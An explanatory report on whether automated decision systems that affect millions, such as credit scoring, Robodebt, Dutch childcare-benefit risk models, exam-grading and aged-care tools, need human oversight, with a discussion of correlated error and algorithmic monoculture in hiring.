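# Human oversight of AI systems that decide for millions of people, short of superintelligence

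## The question and its terms

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces the score or recommendation used to make it. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and employers to sort job applications. Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can step in, either on single decisions or on the system as a whole. Much of the public argument about controlling AI concerns machines far more capable than any person, which do not exist. The systems that now decide about loans and benefits do not have such abilities, and some contain no AI at all. Courts, regulators and researchers still disagree about whether these systems need human oversight, what form it should take, and who is responsible when the systems go wrong.

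### From data to refusal

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of rural Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He pursued the matter until it reached a tribunal, so the steps behind the refusal are unusually well documented. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes them.

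Svea Ekonomi drew on its own records, a register of payment defaults, and a score from an outside scoring service. Neither the records nor the register contained any default by the applicant. The company did not look into his income or financial situation, and its application process did not require that information, but a person could have intervened by asking what he earned.

Because he had no history of default, his score came from his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. The scoring system gave fewer points to members of groups in which poor credit records were more common. Men default more often than women, so he received fewer points than a woman would have. Finnish speakers also received fewer than Swedish-speaking Finns. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Whoever approved this method could have asked whether it should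 use such facts at all, and that check would have protected this applicant and every later one.

A loan officer could have opened the file between the score and the refusal and seen that a man with a clean record was failing because of his language and address. The company's online service did not work that way. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later examined the service after a different customer complained about an upper age limit, and classed it as automated decision-making under EU data protection law, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish notice republished by the European Data Protection Board.

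When the man asked for reasons, the company first answered that its decision required no justification. Later it pointed to the credit rating, explained that such ratings do not consider the individual's own creditworthiness, and agreed that this may seem unfair to an applicant. Whoever handled his request could have reopened the application, but Svea Ekonomi defended the refusal. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The company did not appeal. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting. She added that the procedure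 itself was not exceptional and that, as far as her office knew, other creditors scored people in a similar way.

Refused customers find it hard to dispute a calculation they cannot see, so what they can learn at that late stage matters. In an Austrian case, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth only €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must explain which of her personal data it had used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

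### Rules, models and agents

The term "automated decision system" covers software with and without machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains when the rules on such systems apply to federal departments, covers everything from fixed rules to neural networks. It excludes programs that apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, without replacing anyone's judgment. This report's definition includes them, because a correct age rule still produces a wrong refusal when the register has the wrong date of birth.

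"AI system" is a narrower term. Under the EU's AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A program that only executes rules its programmers wrote fits that description poorly. The boundary is not sharp, and the European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the definition mechanically. The distinction matters little to the person affected, because a benefit claimant who loses her income to a formula is no better off than one who loses it to a neural network.

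The technical differences matter more to anyone who has to check the system. With fixed rules, people write down the conditions and the program applies them, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. In principle, an official can read such a rule and see what is wrong with it. A learned model gets its rule from past cases. Training adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs fit the recorded outcomes, and the result may be a formula that few people can read. Credit scoring usually rests on the statistical assumption that a person will behave as similar people have behaved before.

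An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. An agent that handled an insurance claim might request medical records, compare them with the policy, query a hospital and send a refusal. In the Finnish case the data, the score and the refusal were separate stages, so it is easy to see where a person could have intervened. An agent may make dozens of small choices, each depending on the one before, so the deployer has to decide in advance at which of them the agent should stop and wait for a person.

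### Decision, recommendation, ranking

A decision settles what happens to a person, while a recommendation leaves that to someone else, at least formally. This distinction was hard to apply in a German case in which a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the private credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

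The court did not accept that this took SCHUFA outside the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that, under the opposite reading, the agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score.

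This test depends on what the lender does with a score, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another. The distinction can also be hard to draw within a single organisation. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions. The supervisor proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting on its own. California's employment rules take a similar approach. They define an automated-decision system as one that "makes a decision or facilitates human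 decision making", according to the text printed in JD Supra's *California’s Wait Is Nearly Over*.

A ranking becomes a decision when somebody applies a cutoff. If an employer interviews only the top 20 of 2,000 applicants ranked by software, the software has in effect rejected the other 1,980. The Canadian guide therefore covers CV-screening tools that pass the best performers on to an interview. Content ranking on social media is less clearly a decision, because the position of one post rarely matters much to one reader. Any serious effects build up over many rankings.

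### Who runs the system, and for how many

The provider builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the agency or company that uses it on people. This roughly matches the AI Act's definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets side by side. Under the Act, the provider markets the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. In the Finnish case, the outside scoring service was the provider and Svea Ekonomi the deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. A deployer that buys a score from another company keeps its own legal duties. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, holds banks responsible for lawful lending whether they assess customers themselves or use an external rating.

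A population-scale system is a single automated decision system whose outputs settle important matters for hundreds of thousands of people or more, a threshold chosen by convention. Several organizations can share one system. If fifty lenders buy scores from the same agency, each may have a modest number of customers, but a single model shapes the outcome for all of them. For the purposes of oversight, that is one system, and a reviewer at one lender would see only a small part of what it does.

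As of October 2026 such systems are in ordinary use. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report of September 2025 lists eligibility for social benefits, recruitment, credit approval and medical diagnosis among the areas where organisations increasingly rely on them. In hiring, California's new rules require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Insurers use automated systems to price policies and sort claims, and social media platforms use learned models to rank what each user sees. In Finland, eight years after the tribunal's ruling, some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their credit-scoring models complied with equality law, according to FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8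 April 2026* (2026).

### What "before superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers expect it to arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which is better at building the next one, and so on, perhaps faster each time.

In the question of whether AI needs human oversight "before" superintelligence, "before" is better read as referring to a range of systems than to a period of time. The range covers all systems that fall short of superintelligence, including those in use today, even the simplest. What triggers a duty to oversee them has two possible answers. One is that a system needs oversight once it can do certain dangerous things, which is the idea behind the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies. The other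 is that the duty depends on what the system decides and for how many people.

A system's capability does not determine how important its decisions are. Svea Ekonomi's scoring needed little more than group statistics and addition, and would not approach any threshold for dangerous capability. A far more capable model that suggests titles for holiday photographs decides nothing important. Existing law on automated decisions mostly applies according to the effect on people, not the system's capability. The GDPR's restriction depends on the effect on the person, and Canada's directive on whether the decision can affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, whatever the technique. One can accept both triggers, since a very capable system might need oversight for what it could do and a crude one for what it is already doing.

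### The argument in six premises

The case for putting population-scale systems under human oversight now runs as follows.

1. Systems far short of superintelligence can seriously harm large numbers of people.
2. One system that decides for millions brings risks that many separate officials do not.
3. Existing arrangements often leave nobody answerable for the system's decisions.
4. Human oversight reduces the harm or closes that gap.
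5. The benefits of oversight exceed its costs.
6. Waiting for more capable systems gains nothing.

Someone could accept that these systems do harm and that nobody is held accountable for it, but still reject the conclusion because they think oversight does not work or costs more than it saves. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on premises 4 and 5, which are also the most disputed.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known criticism of premise 4. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they require of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concludes that most of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate and letting agencies and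 vendors shift blame to front-line staff. But Green uses "human oversight" to mean case-by-case review, in which a person exercises judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output. He wants to replace this with institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify a system in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before using it. A reader can therefore accept all of his evidence and still hold premise 4, provided that "oversight" in that premise includes control of the whole system.

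People disagree about premise 5 partly because they disagree about how well humans would decide instead. Green himself cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If they can, a person who overrides the system may add errors. Green also cites Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision, and Reuben Binns's opposing argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. Consistency also matters to premise 2. Governments adopt algorithms partly because they treat like cases alike, so a mistake in one case will be repeated in similar ones.

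Premise 1 has fewer opponents. Even Green, who has doubts about oversight, points to high error rates in algorithms for criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. Premise 6 depends partly on a forecast, since someone who expects much better systems soon may think rules for today's scoring models would be out of date before they took effect. Either side can cite the Finnish case on premise 3. An ombudsman and a tribunal held the company accountable under ordinary discrimination law, but this took two years and eight months and required an applicant who refused to accept that the decision needed no justification.

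## Harm done by simple automated systems

The Finnish credit score kept one man from buying building materials. Premise 1, however, is about serious harm to large numbers of people, and the best-documented examples come from government benefits. In Australia and the Netherlands, official inquiries questioned ministers and officials about how the harm happened.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared annual income figures from the tax office with the earnings that people had reported while on benefits. A mismatch was weak evidence of overpayment, because the department assessed benefits by the fortnight and the tax figures covered a year. Officers had previously followed up mismatches by hand and could ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt dropped that step and instead sent claimants a letter asking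 them to confirm or correct the annual figure. If they did not reply, or could not supply the details, the software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

An invented example shows the flaw in averaging. Suppose a woman has no earnings for 13 fortnights and lives on a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. But averaging spreads her A$26,000 income evenly over the year, which assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work. That is A$850 above the A$150 threshold, so the formula cuts her benefit by A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, creating a debt of A$5,525.

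The same formula gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom earn so steadily. Students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Its author wrote an expert report for the later inquiry.

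*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for that inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Some 381,000 of them faced demands for repayment, often from private debt collectors, and the government recovered more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023). In a statement on the inquiry, the Prime Minister of Australia gave a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

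People could object, and many did. A claimant with old payslips could have the figure corrected, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long. Markers on the files of vulnerable claimants should have kept some of them out of the scheme or got them extra help. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department applied these markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so none of these cases took the issue to a higher court.

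The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year stated that the law did not need to change. In her preface, Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also named four bodies that should have acted as checks, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, and found that none had hindered the scheme.

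Officials also failed to think through what a debt implied. The department could add a penalty, which made sense only if the claimant had failed to report a change in income. In a passage of the report reproduced by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, Holmes objected that averaging could not prove the debt, and that a penalty also required compelling evidence of a breach.

A court case ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, who had an averaged debt, challenged it in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action for a reported A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. SBS reported that Holmes advised against a separate compensation scheme because she thought it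 would be too complex, and recommended higher benefit payments instead. The claimants' lawyers then used evidence from her inquiry to reopen the class action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, bringing agreed compensation to A$587 million, excluding refunds.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt contained no machine learning. The Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to check childcare benefit claims, but rules and decisions made by people caused most of the harm.

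The administration pays the benefit as an advance towards childcare costs and settles the final amount after the year ends. The benefit can exceed €10,000 a year for a family with several children in childcare. The administration's benefits department trained a risk model on past applications it had classed as correct or incorrect, then used it to score new ones. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores.

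A July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that from March 2016 to October 2018 one of this model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the department did not need for the purpose. In 2018 the department also still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. The authority concluded that the department's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and announced a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021.

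The manual check was a poor form of human oversight. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. An official in that position knows that a file is suspect but cannot judge whether the suspicion is reasonable, and has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the file.

The model did not affect what happened after a mistake came to light. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath, describes the practice. The department read the law as all or nothing. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution would have had to repay the whole €10,000, not a sum in proportion to the shortfall. In some fraud investigations, the department stopped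 payments to all the parents who used a particular childminding agency before it had established that any of them had done wrong. Parents whom it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable repayment plan.

Courts did little to help the parents at first, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, advised in March 2017 that the department had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. The parents' own lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept raising the issue. The Council of State abandoned its strict reading in October 2019, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

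Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By the end of 2024, nearly 70,000 had applied for redress, and the state had recognised more than 35,000 as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, which comes to more than €1 billion in total. These figures include parents whom officials picked out without the model, so they are not a count of the people it harmed.

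### Care hours and exam grades

Two American states used formulas to decide how much help disabled people received at home. In Arkansas, nurses used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care until 2016. After that, they asked each person a long list of standard questions, and software used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. Care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The nurse who came to her home could not change the result.

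The programme served several thousand people. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court, and the litigation exposed mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy. A judge struck the method down in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, not because of whether the hours it allotted were adequate.

Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets dropped sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, which was a spreadsheet, calling it a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink, the civil liberties lawyer who brought the case, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because they contained so many errors, then built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was unreliable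 enough to violate the participants' right to due process. People could appeal their budgets, but that is hard without knowing how the state calculated them.

England's exam algorithm of 2020 affected far more people and lasted only days. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the exams regulator, Ofqual, largely disregarded the teachers' grades. Its model started from the school's recent grades in the subject, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier results, and assigned them to pupils in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was therefore unlikely to get it. Very small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades, and these tended to be more generous.

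On 13 August 2020 pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Teachers had supplied the ranking of pupils but could not correct the outcome, and a higher grade from the teacher was not in itself grounds for appeal. After four days of protest the government gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. No one can say exactly how many pupils got the wrong grade from the model, because they never sat the exams.

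### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, for people with no other means of support. The government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. The April 2022 rules allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated decision as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The system checked applicants against government databases and looked for income in their bank accounts. It could count a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf as income.

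The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had also set a very low income limit, so not everyone who dropped out was wrongly refused. The case against the system challenged both the limit and the checks. Refused applicants could appeal, but only online. Those who brought the case argued that the agency rejected 99% of appeals and that its database checks had an error rate of 33% (Roberts, 2026). The government disputes their case.

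In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa (2025) declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed and warned that the changes the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. At the hearing, judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The court had still not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant.

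### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia has since introduced another system whose results staff cannot correct. Since November 2025 the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The funding algorithm follows fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessor supplies most of the information but has no legal power to override the result.

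Assessors had been told that they could apply clinical judgment to the tool's results, but the option disappeared when the programme launched, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2026). SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

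By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, according to evidence to a Senate inquiry reported by iTnews. Requests had risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The assessment system completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so a few hundred requests would be a small share of a normal year's work. But review requests don't measure how often the tool is wrong, because frail people waiting for care may not ask for a review even when the result is wrong, and some who do ask will have received the right result.

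The Commonwealth Ombudsman, one of the bodies that had failed to stop Robodebt, published an investigation into automated aged-care decisions on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate. He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Commission's recommendations, one on review and public access to algorithms and one on a body to audit automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) points out that his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often it erred. The department argues that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them out consistently. Without a measured error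 rate, it is hard to say how much accuracy people lose for that consistency.

The Senate had already passed a bill to allow overrides on 2 July 2026, under which the tool would support assessors' professional judgment and not replace it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor Party opposed the bill, which had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it. In a later motion, the Senate called on the government to abolish the tool. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was still asking for immediate legislation to allow overrides at the end of November. The government has offered a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due in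 the first half of that year.

### Failures of law and politics

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that AI had little to do with the harm. Robodebt used division and subtraction, and Idaho used a spreadsheet. In the Netherlands, a harsh reading of the law turned small errors into ruinous debts, and officials would have applied it just as harshly to files picked at random. Senior people also knew about the faults. Government lawyers had warned about averaging before Robodebt began, and Palmen had told her superiors about the wronged Dutch parents. The Robodebt Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on the investigation that followed.

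In South Africa the court went further and found that exclusion was part of the purpose. Judge Leonard Twala held that the authorities used procedural barriers to keep qualifying people from the grant and so stay within budget, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026). The appeal court may still disagree, but if Twala is right, a more accurate bank check would not have solved the problem, because the government could have used another barrier.

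The sceptic is largely right about where the fault lay, but premise 1 is about the harm, whoever is to blame. A rule that took effect only once advanced AI existed, or that applied only to machine learning, would not have covered Robodebt.

In Robodebt, automation clearly made a bad policy more harmful. When officers had to investigate each mismatch, the department could pursue about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week. The officers' inquiries were slow and expensive, but they could reveal that a claimant had been out of work for half the year. Removing them made the scheme cheap enough to run on hundreds of thousands of people, all exposed to the same mistake (a correlated error). The Dutch case is weaker evidence that automation adds to the harm, because much of the harm would have occurred without the model. The South African case falls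 in between. A low income limit excludes people under any method, but automated bank checks make it possible to enforce the limit against millions of applicants every month.

These cases also became notorious because they went wrong, and royal commissions don't investigate systems that pay people the right benefits. The cases show that simple systems can do serious harm on a large scale, which is all that premise 1 requires, but they don't show how often it happens.

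The sceptic's evidence is harder to reconcile with premise 4, the claim that human oversight reduces harm or makes someone answerable. In Robodebt, lawyers had advised against the method, tribunal members had rejected it, and the Ombudsman had investigated it in 2017. Having a person look at the output might have been enough if ignorance had caused these failures, but the scheme continued because the people who could stop it wanted the savings and those who objected could not stop it. In the preface printed by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

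The Dutch officials had more say over individual files, but their checks exposed parents to the repayment rule. Australia's aged-care assessors may see that a result is wrong but have no authority to change it. The Senate's bill would give them that authority, but it is unclear whether they would correct more errors than they introduced. The Ombudsman's investigation could not settle this because nobody had measured how often the tool was wrong.

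## Why one system deciding for millions differs from many officials

Robodebt applied one faulty formula to hundreds of thousands of people, but thousands of officials working by hand would also have made mistakes. Premise 2 is that a single system deciding for millions brings risks that separate officials do not. This can be true even if the system makes no more mistakes than the officials would. If an agency makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 1% wrong, 100,000 are wrong whether software or officials made them. The difference is in who receives the wrong decisions and how often the same people receive them.

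### Correlated and independent error

Errors are independent when a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. When officials occasionally misread a file because they are tired, their errors are close to independent. Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. For example, a model that gets the income of people with two part-time jobs wrong will make errors in many of their cases at once. It will make the same errors next year unless someone changes the model or those people move to different jobs.

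Suppose the agency makes one decision a year on each of the same 10 million people. With independent errors, about 297,000 of them would get at least one wrong decision within three years, but only about ten would get three. With one unchanged model and unchanged circumstances, the same 100,000 people would get three wrong decisions each and nobody else would get any. Spreading the errors is better if most people can recover from one wrong decision but not from three. It helps less with an error that does all its damage the first time, such as a wrongful deportation.

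Independent errors also average out, so the yearly total in this example would nearly always fall within 1,000 of the expected 100,000. But a programmer who changes one threshold in a single model could raise its error rate from 1% to 5% overnight.

Real officials are never fully independent, since they follow the same manual and may share the same prejudices. The Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule did not need a computer to make highly correlated errors. Premise 2 therefore applies to centralised decisions in general, and software matters because it centralises them more completely than a manual does.

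### False alarms and the time needed to check them

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are committing it. Its model correctly flags 9,000 of the fraudsters (90%) and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants (5%). Only about 15% of the 58,500 people flagged are fraudsters. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

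Officials with the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce the same 15%. But if their false alarms were independent from year to year, about 2,500 honest claimants would be wrongly flagged in both years, whereas an unchanged model working from unchanged data would flag all 49,500 again the next year.

Checking the flagged files is feasible. At ten minutes each, they would take 9,750 hours, or about six full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. A proper fraud inquiry takes far longer than ten minutes, but even at ten hours a file the agency would need fewer than 400 people. These staff would not see the files of the 1,000 fraudsters the model missed, because they would check only flagged files.

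Checking every decision is much harder. Spending ten minutes on each of 10 million decisions would take about 1.67 million hours, a year's work for about 1,040 full-time staff. Each would review 9,600 decisions a year and, at a 1% error rate, would see about two wrong ones a week among some 200 correct ones. Even a reviewer who spotted every error would struggle to notice that the errors had a common cause. Someone comparing several hundred wrong decisions side by side would have a better chance.

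### Algorithmic monoculture

Separate organisations can make the same error if they buy their software from the same company. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

In a third invented example, 100,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant. If the employers err independently, all five will reject about 32 of the applicants (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they share one screening model, all five will reject about 20,000, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by the rest. Researchers use the term outcome homogenisation for this pattern, in which the same people get the same result everywhere.

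In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled a different danger, that employers themselves end up with worse hires. Each firm wants the best candidate but has only an imperfect ranking. When firms rank candidates separately, a strong candidate whom one firm underrates may still come top at another, but when they share a ranking, they all underrate the same candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the average quality of decisions can fall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. This does not always happen, but the conditions for it hold in many standard models.

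In 2022, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman objected to such "algorithmic leviathans" shutting people out, even when those people have no race or gender in common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reports that Creel and Hellman went as far as proposing a ban on any one company's algorithm dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending.

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 model) think the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. Suppose 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs. If firms hire in turn from one shared ranking, each takes the best remaining candidate, and ten people end up without a job. If each firm uses its own ranking, ten people still miss out, though they may be different people. On this view, the five-employer example is misleading because it depends on an unstated assumption that employers create more jobs when their errors are independent.

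This argument works for jobs and university places, whose number is roughly fixed. It works less well for decisions that depend on a threshold. A lender can approve everyone who scores high enough, so an error shared by all lenders reduces the number of people who get credit. Similarly, a wrongly refused benefit does not automatically go to someone else. Even with jobs, it matters whether the same ten people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not stay fixed, since firms often experiment with theirs. Creel proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that no one fails everywhere.

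Results from other models are also mixed. In one, summarised in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a shared algorithm can leave firms worse off while improving the average outcome for applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total welfare lost in its hiring market and finds no grave risk overall. But totals and averages are a poor guide here, because a market can do well on both while a small group loses every time.

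### Four million job applications

A single employer can't see what happens to its rejected applicants elsewhere, so for years this debate had little data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

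Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were marked "do not recommend". That usually ended the application, since each position attracted about 2,400 applicants on average, too many for anyone to review. People could take the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session affected every application that pymetrics screened in that period.

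Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them. As a rough comparison, if each position independently turned down half its applicants, about 0.1% would fail at all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Even the least successful applicant would have got 52 recommendations. But when the researchers limited each person to a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

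The study is the best available evidence that outcomes cluster when one vendor does the screening, but it measured rejections, not errors. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game results predict job performance, and ten careful recruiters would also reject a person unsuited to all ten positions.

They argued that such clustering is not normal by citing an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, which removed most of the reasons employers might have to agree. It is therefore unclear how much of the clustering at pymetrics came from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

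Language models could make the problem more widespread, because unconnected employers that screen résumés with one of a few popular models may make the same errors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that the biases of such models in hiring are correlated, so that some groups are excluded everywhere more often than others. It cites earlier work that traced part of the similarity between models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. If so, buying from different vendors may protect applicants less than the number of vendors suggests.

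### Mobley v. Workday

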